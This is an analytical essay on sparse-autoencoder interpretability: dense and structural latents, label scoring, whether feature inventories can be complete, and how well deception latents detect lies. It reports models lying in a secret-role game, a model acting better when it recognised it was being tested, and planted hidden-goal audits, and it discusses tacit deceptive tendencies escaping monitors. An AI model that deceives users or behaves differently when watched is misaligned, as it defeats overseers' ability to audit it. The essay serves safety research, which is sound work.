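The position test measured how far the model's activations on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens extended along each latent's direction. The threshold for passing, a rank correlation of 0.4, is lenient because it accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks, but the latents that passed stood out clearly from the rest. Some of them seem to follow real paragraphs, because adding artificial line breaks did not affect them.

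After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by an unembedding matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. Latents in the nullspace class point in directions that barely affect these scores. At layer 25, only about 0.4% of latents passed the test for this class. Three quarters of those were dense, and they made up 40% of all the SAE's dense latents.

A direction that barely affects the scores directly can still change the prediction, because the model divides the activation by its size before computing the scores. Suppose the part of the activation that determines the scores has length 100, and the model adds another part of length 100 in the nullspace, which favours no token. The total length rises to about 141, so the division shrinks every score by 29%. If the top token led the runner-up by 2 points, its lead falls to 1.4, and its odds over the runner-up fall from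 about 7 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

To test for this mechanism, Sun and colleagues removed the information along a latent's direction and measured the change in the output's entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly. Some nullspace latents had a much larger effect than 50 random latents. Removing the direction of one that stood out lowered the entropy, and this effect shrank considerably when the researchers held the division fixed, as expected if the mechanism is right. But other nullspace latents had hardly any effect on entropy. The 40% figure therefore describes the latents' directions, and only some of those latents have a demonstrated function.

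Alphabet latents are easier to understand. At layer 25, 114 latents passed the test, including 21 dense ones, which made up 20% of the SAE's dense latents. One dense latent is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. The sparse ones are often more specific. One is active on 0.6% of tokens and affects words that start with "sl", like "slide".

Meaningful-word latents occur mainly in early layers, where many have an AUC of about 0.8. Both the latent's activity and the word's category are binary, so the AUC is the average of the share of the latent's active tokens that are content words and the share of its inactive tokens that are not. Guessing would give 0.5. The principal-component class hardly counts as an explanation. One antipodal pair aligns with the direction in which activations vary most, but what it represents is unclear.

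### Why activating texts make poor labels here

Automated labelling depends on what a latent's active tokens have in common. The R latent's active tokens may have nothing in common except what could follow them. Its role becomes obvious from the output tokens it affects, and finding those takes one matrix multiplication.

Position latents pose a different problem because the explainer in Paulo and colleagues' procedure receives 32 tokens at a time, so it cannot determine whether a snippet came from the start of a document or from 900 tokens in.

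Dense latents are also awkward to score, because detection scoring needs snippets on which the latent is inactive. If a latent is active on a random 20% of tokens, the chance that a 32-token snippet contains no active token is $0.8^{32}$, or less than one in a thousand. Dense latents are often active in long runs, so the real chance is higher, but the inactive snippets will still be an unrepresentative sample of text.

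One remedy is to look at a latent's effect on outputs. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, amplified a latent, had the model write text, and asked a judge model to pick that text out from two others using only the latent's label. On SAEs for the residual stream of Gemma 2, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with labels based on activating texts and 56.5% of the time with labels based on the tokens a latent promotes, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels based on activating texts were better at predicting which inputs activate a latent, and labels that combined both sources did best on both tests.

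The gain is modest, and it was measured on random latents, not dense ones. Promoted tokens also do little to explain nullspace latents, which mostly promote obscure tokens that rarely appeared in training. Still, the results support an important part of the structural case, because they show that a latent can get a low label score when the test examines the wrong evidence.

### Dense and unlabelled are different sets

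The inference from dense latents to the whole remainder is much weaker. A latent is dense if it is active often, and unlabelled if its description scores poorly. If 21 latents are 20% of the dense ones at layer 25, that SAE has about 105 dense latents, fewer than 1% of its 16,384. The lenient standard in Llama Scope left about 10% of latents unlabelled, which would be about 1,600 in a dictionary of this size. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different models, but it suggests that dense latents are only about one in sixteen of the unlabelled ones, even if no dense latent has a good label.

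A dictionary with no dense latents can still have badly labelled latents. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues penalised frequent latents so heavily that none in the SAEs they checked was active on more than 10% of tokens. Label scores still varied among the remaining latents, and on Gemma 3 1B the more frequent ones scored slightly lower.

The penalty also shows why removing dense latents doesn't settle much. An ordinary sparsity penalty depends only on the average number of active latents, so one latent active on half of all tokens costs as much as 50 latents active on 1% each. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind, added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency $p_i$. Their penalty has the form

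$$\lambda \sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

With $p_0 = 0.1$, the penalty is $3\lambda$ for the single latent and $0.55\lambda$ for the 50 rare ones combined. Smith and colleagues warned that the penalty might only split a dense latent into several rarer and equally obscure ones, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug". McDougall's team used a variant of the method on Gemma 3. If that model has dense variables like those in Gemma 2, the penalty can't have removed them from the model, only pushed them into rarer latents or into the reconstruction error.

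This implies that some rare, badly labelled latents are fragments of structural variables, which gives the structural reading some support outside the dense set. Ordinary SAEs can also produce such fragments. In feature absorption, a latent for a general feature is inactive wherever a more specific latent covers the case. For example, a latent for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because "short" has its own latent. According to *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a LessWrong post that released a set of alternative SAEs, this happens to latents for parts of speech. A noun latent with hundreds of exceptions would be hard to describe, even if its role were ordinary.

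Other latents may have no good description because the dictionary splits a concept between them arbitrarily. *DECODE* (2026) calls this incoherent splitting, and gives the example of two latents that divide mathematical terms with no discernible rule. Sparse latents can also have simple output functions, as the 93 sparse alphabet latents at layer 25 show. But Sun and colleagues ran only the alphabet and nullspace tests on sparse latents, so their taxonomy gives no estimate of how many sparse unlabelled latents are harmless. It also leaves out the reconstruction error, part of which has a simple linear structure.

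Smith and colleagues provide the best reply to counting latents in this way. They recommend weighting each latent's label score by how often the latent is active. In their example, most of an SAE's latents each represent one pair of words, and a small number of others, one per dimension of the activation, reconstruct everything else. Nearly every latent would have an excellent label, but the labels would explain very little of a typical activation.

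By this measure, the dense latents at layer 25 matter a great deal. About 105 latents are each active on at least 10% of tokens, so on average at least ten of them are active on each token. If the other 1,500 or so unlabelled latents were each active on one token in a thousand, they would add an average of only one or two per token. Most of the unlabelled activity on a typical token could then be structural. But a rare latent for sabotage would barely change a frequency-weighted score.

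### The dense latents that remain unexplained

Even within the dense set, Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the latents. At layer 25, the nullspace and alphabet classes alone cover up to 60% of the dense latents, so average coverage in the other layers must be below half. In the middle layers, which make up most of the model, dense latents seem to represent concepts instead of grammar or output. A variable related to deception would more likely be there than among the alphabet latents. Nearly all of the classification also comes from one small model, Gemma 2 2B, and one dictionary size. A larger model may represent information on every token that Gemma 2 2B does not.

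The low figure may partly result from counting latents instead of variables. Dense latents are active together so often that an SAE gains little from aligning each one with a true variable of the model, because mixtures reconstruct the activations just as well. Suppose a latent is an equal mixture of eight independent variables. Its correlation with each is $1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.35$, so it would fail a cut-off of 0.4 on all eight, even if researchers already understood them all.

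*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives another reason to expect latents that match no single variable. When a feature occupies several dimensions, the standard objective rewards extra directions inside that space, even if a smaller set would span it. For example, if a feature occupies a plane, two latents along the axes need a total strength of 2 to represent an activation at (1, 1), while a single diagonal latent needs only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$. A penalty on total strength therefore favours adding the diagonal latent, which then looks like a third feature.

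Both effects would produce unexplained latents without any unexplained variables, but that doesn't show that they account for the unexplained half. A mixture could just as well include a variable that nobody has identified.

### Structural variables that carry content

A variable can have a structural role and still carry content that matters for safety. Context-binding latents are the clearest case. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found an antipodal pair of latents that seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When an explainer model was given examples for one of these latents from a single document, it produced specific labels, such as totalitarian ideologies, childhood trauma or the band Greta Van Fleet. The labels became vague when the examples came from different documents,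 such as a specific action or event that is happening or has happened. Sun and colleagues suggest that the pair may work like a register that holds the current topic.

They tested this by steering. The model read at least 400 tokens of a document and wrote a continuation, first normally and then with its activations pushed towards one latent of a pair or the other. A judge model compared each continuation with passages that had activated each latent and chose which set it resembled, or answered "unclear". For several pairs, more than 75% of the changes in judgement went in the intended direction, compared with roughly 50% expected by chance.

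For the pairs whose results the paper lists in detail, from layers 12 to 17, the judge answered "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the comparison passages came from the same document, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other documents. This difference would be expected if the document sets a latent's meaning. A latent with an abstract but constant meaning might also produce it if the judge could not recognise that meaning across topics, which Sun and colleagues say is hard to rule out. Running the same comparison on ordinary sparse latents would show how much of the increase comes from changing documents alone.

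If the register interpretation is right, an inventory could include every latent, label each one correctly, and still omit something important, because a label such as "current topic" doesn't record what the register holds in a given conversation. If a model were misleading its user, the register might hold the fact that it was doing so. Nobody has observed a register with this content, but the possibility means that showing a latent is structural doesn't show that it is irrelevant to safety.

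A defender of the structural reading can reply that the content has to come from somewhere. If the register only marks which topic is current, the topic probably has its own latents, like those for deception and secrecy in Claude 3 Sonnet, which an auditor can inspect. Registers would also be relatively easy to monitor, since dense latents are few and often active. The reply fails if a register can hold something that no labelled latent represents. The steering results don't settle whether one can, because the relevant topic was always in the prompt and so available to later layers.

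The distinction between a slot and its contents seems to extend beyond these pairs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied the same layer of Gemma 2 2B with different SAEs. They call a latent value-like if it goes with fixed information, such as which country a city is in, and pointer-like if it supports an operation on whatever the context supplies, such as copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a phrase. They removed each latent in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the token scores. The effects of value-like latents more often stayed within a few directions, while those of pointer-like latents mostly scattered. Output-based labels, which help with alphabet latents, would help much less with pointer-like ones, because the output depends on what the model is copying.

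The pointer-like latents were also few. Each of the three purely in-context tasks yielded between 4 and 78, compared with 2,828 to 12,900 for the facts about cities. Hoang and colleagues selected these latents by task, so they are not necessarily dense. If they are sparse, then sparse latents can also have labels that omit the content.

A variable that represents only a position can determine which content the model uses. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) studied how Gemma 2 2B Instruct answers questions about lists of statements such as "John fills a cup with beer". It tested the hypothesis that the model first finds the position of the right statement, such as "third statement", and then retrieves the name from there. On inputs that a classifier selected using SAE latents, interventions on this position variable had the predicted effect on the model's answer 98% of the time.

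Position might also matter more directly to an audit. A model that behaved worse late in long conversations would need a variable for how far along it was, and the latents that track distance from the start of the text would be obvious candidates. The inventory would contain that variable under a correct and harmless-looking label. An auditor would have to trace which later computations use it to find the danger.

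## The case that completeness is the wrong standard

An auditor who traces how a harmless-looking position variable affects later computation is doing more than reading an inventory. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the first author of its progress update on frequency penalties, thinks understanding a model will often require this kind of tracing. In a personal essay, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), he argues that the plan to catalogue a model's features and check each one depends on assumptions that are probably false. If so, a dictionary could have no remainder and still fail to describe the model.

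### What a catalogue takes for granted

Smith separates three claims that researchers often run together:

- **Weak linear representation:** some or many of the variables a model uses are directions in its activation space.
- **Strong linear representation:** all of them are, or nearly all.
- **Monosemanticity:** each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation.

A lot of evidence supports the weak claim, including the latents described so far. That evidence provides little support for the strong claim, because a method designed to find directions will return directions whether or not the model also uses something else.

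A catalogue describes the whole model only if the strong linear claim and monosemanticity are both true. If the strong claim is false, some of the model's variables are not directions, so no dictionary of any width lists them as single entries. If monosemanticity is false, the catalogue could contain every variable and still have entries that nobody can interpret. In the comments under the essay, Smith adds that the two claims are logically independent, since a model could store interpretable variables in a more complicated format, or work entirely with directions that make no sense to people.

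Enumerative safety depends on both. Smith also points out that scoring a dictionary by its share of interpretable latents assumes monosemanticity. If that assumption is false, some unlabelled latents accurately represent variables that have no interpretable meaning on their own, and a better dictionary would contain them too.

One commenter doubted that existing techniques could distinguish a model with nonlinear variables from one whose variables are linear but unreadable. Smith agreed that the linear claim is hard to test on its own, but thought its stronger versions predict that a wide enough or well-tuned SAE should settle on a fixed set of true features. Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

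### Variables that make sense only inside a computation

A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which has a simple role but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model had such a variable, the texts on which it equalled four might have nothing in common, and it might not promote any particular tokens. It then couldn't be labelled by either the texts or the tokens, though anyone who knew the procedure would understand it immediately. Smith argues that it would be surprising if language models had no such variables, unless a single pass through a model can only do shallow computation, but does not claim to have found one.

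On the structural reading, a latent can get a bad label because the labeller looked at the wrong evidence. Smith's example goes further, because no evidence about the counter alone would be enough to label it correctly. The labeller would have to find out which parts of the model write to the counter and which read it.

Researchers already describe some features by their role in a circuit. In a July 2025 note, Anthropic's Chris Olah writes prev(X) for a feature that is active when the previous token was X, and say(X) for one that makes the model produce X. He uses them to explain how an induction head, a component that continues repeated sequences, works. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head uses prev(A) to locate the earlier B and then activates say(B). prev(A) has an exact role in this circuit, even though the tokens on which it is active can be any words.

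A good label can also suggest the wrong role for a latent. Smith used SAEs to study how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, where the verb has to agree with a noun several words back. Several latents seemed to carry whether the noun was singular or plural. But for many of them, the top-activating texts from the whole dataset suggested something more specific. A labeller who saw only those texts would probably have described the more specific pattern, and someone searching the labels for grammatical number would have missed these latents.

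Smith, adapting Wittgenstein, concludes that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use need not be the same everywhere. A mismatch between a latent's label and its use could matter for safety if, for example, a latent labelled "spy fiction" also helped determine what a model hid from its user in some narrow setting.

### Parts and combinations

Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three variables for colour and three for shape. An SAE with spare latents could instead learn nine latents, one for each combination. Lieberum and colleagues raised this "red triangle" problem, and Smith considers what happens as dictionaries grow. With $k$ attributes that each take $m$ values, there are $km$ parts but $m^k$ combinations, so five attributes with ten values each have 50 parts and 100,000 combinations. A dictionary could keep gaining well-labelled latents for a long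 time without getting closer to the 50 variables the model uses.

This weakens Olah's argument that the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet miss a vast number of features. If the model represents a San Francisco coffee shop by combining a street, a type of business and a few other parts, a dictionary with no latent for the coffee shop may not be missing anything.

A list of features leaves out how the model combines them. A red circle beside a blue square has the same four features as a blue circle beside a red square. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) asks whether models have structure beyond a "bag of features", and notes that most computer programs use data structures far more intricate than sets. This could matter in an audit, because latents for deception, the user and the assistant might all be active both when a user lies to the assistant and when the assistant lies to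 a user. An auditor with perfect labels could not tell which was happening unless other latents encoded who was deceiving whom.

### Knowledge without a feature

Smith's most far-reaching argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents something tacitly if no part stands for that thing but the system still behaves accordingly.

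A chess player may well picture the board explicitly. But choosing a move on the imagined board is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board, so a second picture inside the first would not help. Eventually, some processes must produce moves without relying on another picture. The rule for how knights move might exist only in those processes, with no feature that represents it.

A system may act for a reason that none of its internal variables represents. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, might choose one move over another because it came out ahead in a search 200 moves deep. Some variable presumably records the choice, but there may be no variable for the reason. Smith uses AlphaZero only as a clear example and would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model. Bacteria also pursue reproductive fitness quite effectively through many separate behaviours,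 though nothing inside them represents that goal.

These examples show that tacit goals are possible, but they do not show that a language model's dangerous tendencies would be tacit. To lie about a particular fact, a model probably has to represent the truth in some form, and the latents for secrecy and internal conflict in Claude 3 Sonnet show that at least some relevant variables are explicit. A general tendency to mislead people is a better candidate for being tacit, because it could be the sum of many small habits, each harmless by itself. An inventory might then list every variable involved without any entry looking dangerous.

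Smith has since become more confident, writing in a later review of the essay that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". Smith also named tacit representation as one of the points most likely to stay relevant.

### Dictionaries as a source of hypotheses

Even if a dictionary doesn't describe the model, it may help researchers discover unknown concepts, a use that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have specified it beforehand, even if it is familiar once pointed out. They found that SAEs had mostly disappointed on tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance, such as detecting it in a text or steering a model towards it, and that simpler methods did better there. SAEs had succeeded on tasks where the goal was to find the concept.

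In one of their examples, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, selected the latents that best predicted how much engagement a headline got, and labelled only those. Each label became a hypothesis of the form "headlines with this concept get more engagement". This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, which included asking a language model directly. Another study used SAEs to look for what predicts raters' choices between chatbot responses, and found that raters often preferred toxic ones.

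Once someone has stated either result, it no longer depends on the dictionary. A researcher can mark which responses are toxic and count how often they win without using the latent. If the latent was active on only half of the toxic responses, or its label was slightly wrong, that would not affect the count.

The same approach works in biology. Anthropic's July 2025 notes describe a latent in a protein model that was active on a known sequence pattern and on one protein whose database entry did not mention the pattern. The researchers checked other databases and found the entry was incomplete. In another protein model, some latents were useful for predicting how well a type of cell would produce a protein, although nobody could say what the latents represented.

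These checks catch false alarms but not omissions. If a feature has no latent, researchers get no hypothesis about it to test. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for auditing, such as finding out what a hiring tool bases its decisions on, but their method gives no reason to think the resulting list is complete. The method avoids the problem of the remainder because it makes no claims that any feature is absent.

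### The safety claims that survive

Giving up completeness still leaves several claims that would be worth having in a safety case.

| Claim | What it needs | Complete inventory? |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents X, and X affects its output | One latent, plus an intervention or an independent check | No |
| This mechanism does not use latents A, B and C on these inputs | An account of the mechanism and tests that remove A, B and C | No |
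| A search that finds a known share of planted problems found none here | Planted problems that resemble the real ones | No |
| This mechanism does not use deception in any form | Every variable that carries deception, including any in the error | Yes, for deception |
| No feature makes the model deceive its users | Every feature the model uses | Yes, or separate evidence about the missing ones |
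| The model will never deceive its users | All of that, plus a reason to exclude tacit tendencies and dangerous combinations | Yes, and more |

The claim about a named mechanism is weaker than it looks. If a deception latent captures only part of the model's deception feature, removing the latent leaves the rest in the error, where the mechanism can still use it. Models also self-repair, with later components compensating for one that researchers have removed, so the output may stay the same even though the mechanism normally relies on the latent.

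A claim based on a search needs an estimate of how often the search finds problems that exist. One way to estimate this is to plant problems in models and count how many the searchers find. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei describes an exercise at Anthropic, the company he heads, in which one team gave a model a flaw and several others tried to identify it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

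Suppose searchers found all of 20 planted problems. The 95% lower bound on their chance of finding another one like them would be $0.05^{1/20} \approx 86\%$. If the prior probability of such a problem was 10%, a search that had an 86% chance of finding it but found nothing would reduce that probability to about 1.5%. To raise the lower bound to 99%, searchers would have to find all of 299 planted problems.

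All of this assumes that real problems are as easy to find as planted ones. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives a reason to doubt that. In one exercise, people searching for a model's hidden goal had access to its training data, a small fraction of which was obviously suspicious documents. Some of the successful solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search. If a goal emerged by accident, the training data might contain no such documents.

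### Problems nobody thought to look for

Supporters of enumeration can accept every row of the table and still object that the surviving claims leave out the most worrying case, a danger that nobody has imagined. Planted examples of deception measure how well a search finds deception, but nobody can plant examples of a danger they haven't imagined. Elhage and colleagues hoped that enumeration would cover those dangers too.

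Olah also gave a reason to distrust searches that start from a named concept. In an image model, the layer just before a dog-head detector may have only separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Together these predict a dog head very well, so someone who looked for a dog-head detector in that layer would appear to find one. Building up from small parts is meant to avoid this mistake. On the number of parts, Olah hoped that features would fall into families, such as "token X in language Y", so that people could understand many of them together.

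Discovery with SAEs partly answers the objection, since it can turn up problems that nobody specified. But finding an unexpected problem is much easier than showing that there are no others, which does seem to require a universal claim. Smith's arguments apply here too, though. If tendencies can be tacit, a claim about every feature still doesn't cover everything the model might do. Anyone who wants to rule out unimagined dangers needs an account of the model's whole computation, which is more than an inventory.

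Leo Gao of OpenAI, first author of the paper on GPT-4's dictionary, thinks full understanding is still worth attempting. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal opinion piece, Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can leave wrong assumptions uncorrected for a long time. Gao reports progress since 2022, when explaining one behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. Circuits of about half a dozen attention channels and neurons now explain behaviours of roughly the same complexity, although these circuits come from models trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. Gao also says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of understanding that the field can devise.

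One commenter replied that even a perfect answer to a single question about a model requires an argument that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer, which brings back the problem of completeness. Another defended the ambitious goal because using a partial method to correct a model creates pressure toward evading that method, and a deeper understanding may be harder to evade.

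### What interpretability teams now aim for

In most of their recent statements, leading teams ask for less than a complete inventory. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, far more than Anthropic had found. He nevertheless wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the long run, he hoped for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of issues. Both goals concern how reliably a search finds problems.

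Google DeepMind's team went further in December 2025 and gave up on complete reverse-engineering. They wrote that the approximation error of dictionary methods "shows no signs of going away", though they still rated SAEs highly for unsupervised discovery. They believe models have some legible structure and a long tail of messy heuristics, and they are comfortable with strategies that "ignore/bound" the heuristics. Of these two options, only a bound on what the heuristics can do would support a safety claim, because it would be evidence that they are harmless.

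Their main example of useful partial understanding is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the existing tests, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed that recognition by subtracting a single direction, derived from one pair of contrasting prompts, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers learned that the clean test results were misleading without a feature inventory.

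Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, described a similar standard in a July 2025 podcast interview. According to Rob Wiblin's summary, picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill the gaps. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* emphasizes debugging, which means tracing a known problem to the parts of the model and the training data that caused it.

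By 2026, Anthropic's team page described mapping internal mechanisms as the team's early work. The team now increasingly applies its methods to real models, to explain their behaviour and find problems that are hard to see from outside. One of its newer results suggests a narrower kind of completeness. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude has a small, privileged set of representations that it can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. Olah suggested in 2023 that safety claims might only need to cover "deliberate" failures. If deliberate deception has to pass through the small set, an auditor could try to list only that set completely. The auditor would first have to show that the automatic processing cannot produce deception by itself, which is doubtful if tendencies can be tacit.

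## How much of a dictionary the labels really explain

All three positions depend on sorting a dictionary's latents into explained and unexplained ones. Researchers usually do this by setting a threshold on a label score, and the result varies greatly with the threshold, the scoring formula and the unit they count in. The scores are also weak evidence of whether a latent is active *every* time its concept is present, and a claim of absence depends on that.

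### How the threshold sets the unlabelled share

Two labels that Paulo and colleagues published in 2024 illustrate what detection scores mean in practice. Guessing would score 0.5. A label for feminine pronouns and other words that indicate a woman scored 0.95. Another, for assorted nouns related to sports, social groups and objects, scored 0.70, though few readers would say it explains the latent.

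*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports label scores for every latent in two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a small open model. The average score was 0.72. Requiring a score of at least 0.62 would leave a quarter of the latents unlabelled, and requiring 0.80 would leave three quarters. Sampling error also affects which labels pass, because a label that is right 70% of the time will usually score between 0.64 and 0.76 on 200 snippets.

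The numbers are similar for other dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median scores of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, so a threshold of 0.75 would leave about half of its latents unlabelled. More training data hardly helps. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training an SAE for Gemma 2 2B on 100 times as much data raised its label score from 0.703 to 0.712.

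The score also depends on the formula. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) shows a judge four active and four inactive contexts, then takes the harmonic mean of the share of active contexts the label matches and the share of inactive ones it rejects. A label so broad that it matches everything has an accuracy of 0.5 but scores 0 on this measure. A label that matches only one active context and rejects all four inactive ones has an accuracy of 0.63 but scores 0.40.

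Some studies exclude the unlabelled latents. *ScopeSAE* (2026) scores 100 latents drawn from a pool already filtered by activation and number of contexts. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to look for quirks that researchers trained into a model, and drops every latent without a label from both the numerator and the denominator. These exclusions may suit a comparison of methods, but the resulting averages give no information about the excluded latents.

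### What to count

Even with a fixed threshold, the unlabelled share depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a dictionary of 1,000 latents is run on 10,000 tokens. The figures below are invented, and "effect" is how much switching off a latent changes the output, in arbitrary units.

| Group | Latents | Activations per latent | Total activations | Effect per activation | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
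| Labelled, rare | 900 | 20 | 18,000 | 1 | 18,000 |
| Unlabelled, rare | 90 | 20 | 1,800 | 5 | 9,000 |
| Unlabelled, dense | 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 0.1 | 3,000 |
| **Unlabelled share** | **10%** | | **64%** | | **40%** |

The same labels explain 90% of the latents, 36% of the activations and 60% of the effect, though in a real model self-repair keeps effects from adding up this neatly. Someone who wants to know how much of the list is readable should count latents, while someone trying to follow how the model processes a typical sentence should count activations.

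None of the three shares suits a claim of absence, since a single rare latent for sabotage would barely change any of them.

### When an inactive latent is evidence

In July 2024, researchers at Anthropic distinguished a latent's specificity from its sensitivity. *Specificity* is the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active, which statisticians usually call precision. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the latent is active when the concept is present.

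An inactive latent is strong evidence that a concept is absent only if the latent has high sensitivity, meaning that it usually activates when the concept is present. Suppose that 10% of texts are deceptive and that a deception latent never activates on the others. If the latent activates on 90% of deceptive texts, then by Bayes' rule, finding it inactive lowers the probability of deception from 10% to 1.1%. If it activates on 10% of them, the probability falls only to 9.1%.

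When a concept is rare, standard scoring can barely distinguish a latent that detects every instance from one that misses most of them. Suppose deception occurs in one snippet in 1,000, and a latent is active on only a tenth of those. The scorer receives 100 active snippets, all deceptive, and 100 random inactive ones. There is a 91% chance that none of the inactive snippets is deceptive, in which case the label "deception" can get a perfect score even though the latent misses 90% of deceptive snippets. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive examples needs refinement.

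Standard scoring does reveal poor specificity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, labels had an average recall of 0.64, so the scorer missed the concept in about a third of the active examples. The labels were based mostly on the strongest activations, while the test included weaker ones.

To measure sensitivity, the Anthropic researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets for their relevance to each of several concepts. They checked whether the latents that Templeton and colleagues highlighted for those concepts were active on the most relevant snippets. The latents for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions were mostly inactive. For example, the brain-sciences latent was inactive on a passage about axons failing to grow through scar tissue in the central nervous system.

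Other latents covered some of the gaps, including one that was active mainly very close to the word "brain". One latent for the history of tourist attractions was active on every top-rated snippet for its concept. So a group of latents can be much more sensitive than the single latent with the most obvious label. But even with groups, the researchers could not account for all clear instances of the concepts, and they thought undiscovered features might be part of the reason.

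Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, got much better results with a narrower test. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, had it write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the latent. In the Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents, most of the latents they tested did well. But of 1,347 latents with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters, who did not know which texts were which, judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples. They said the same of 83% of other real examples, so bad imitations don't explain the failures.

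The narrower test is also lenient. It covers only latents that are fairly common and that stay active when the surrounding text is cut short, and these requirements excluded 79% of latents in the million-latent dictionaries. It also uses close imitations of known examples, whereas a label usually covers more. When Tian and colleagues added automated labels to the writing prompt in early trials, the new texts activated the latents less often.

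Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Paulo and colleagues, however, found higher label scores in wider dictionaries. Widening a dictionary can therefore raise its label scores while making each inactive latent weaker evidence that the concept in its label is absent.

Feature absorption is one known cause of poor sensitivity, and the training objective rewards it. Every text about algebra is also about maths, so a dictionary could represent it with two active latents. But if the algebra latent's direction also includes the maths direction, that latent alone gives an equally good reconstruction, and using one fewer active latent lowers the objective by $\lambda$. The maths latent stays inactive on algebra, but its label can still score well because everything that activates it is about maths.

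A deception latent could have a similar gap for insurance fraud. An auditor who reads every label would still find the insurance-fraud latent, so absorption harms the monitoring of a single latent more than a review of the whole inventory. Absorption may not be the only cause of the decline, since Tian and colleagues found the decline in all seven types of SAE they compared, including Matryoshka SAEs, which researchers designed to reduce such problems.

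### Deception latents during lies

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested labels for deception on models that were lying in *The Secret Agenda*. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing team. They gave each model a made-up transcript of the earlier rounds and told it that it was the secret leader. The other players then demanded to know which side it was on, and a truthful answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once.

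The researchers then looked at Gemma Scope latents during such lies. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most examples. Only one of the expected latents, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In a separate test on Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 deception-related latents up or down. The model kept lying about its side, though the same technique did stop it from mentioning bananas.

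These results are preliminary, with between 2 and 30 trials per model. A player's lie in a game may also differ from the deception that worries safety researchers. An auditor who watched every latent with a deception-related label would at least have noticed the secrecy latent, but in a game about secret roles, that latent might be just as active when a model tells the truth.

Like the betrayal latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, the inactive latents may track deception only as a topic. The sentence "I am a Liberal" has the same wording whether it is true or false, and it does not resemble a story about betrayal.

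Unlabelled activations seemed more useful in another experiment on insider trading. DeLeeuw and colleagues tested Llama 70B on 149 prompts that tempted it to trade illegally, and the overall pattern of active latents differed between cases where it traded and those where it refused. But the latents that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "quantity fields in structured data", so the pattern may partly reflect differences in the prompts' wording.

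### The same meaning in another form

A more controlled test changes the form of a sentence but keeps its meaning. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used Serbian, which has Latin and Cyrillic alphabets with an exact conversion between them. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3 27B, along with paraphrases that native speakers had checked. Karne then selected Gemma Scope 2 latents that had a Neuronpedia label describing content and were active at the end of both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. Such a latent should also be active on other versions of that sentence. The table gives the share of cases in which it was not.

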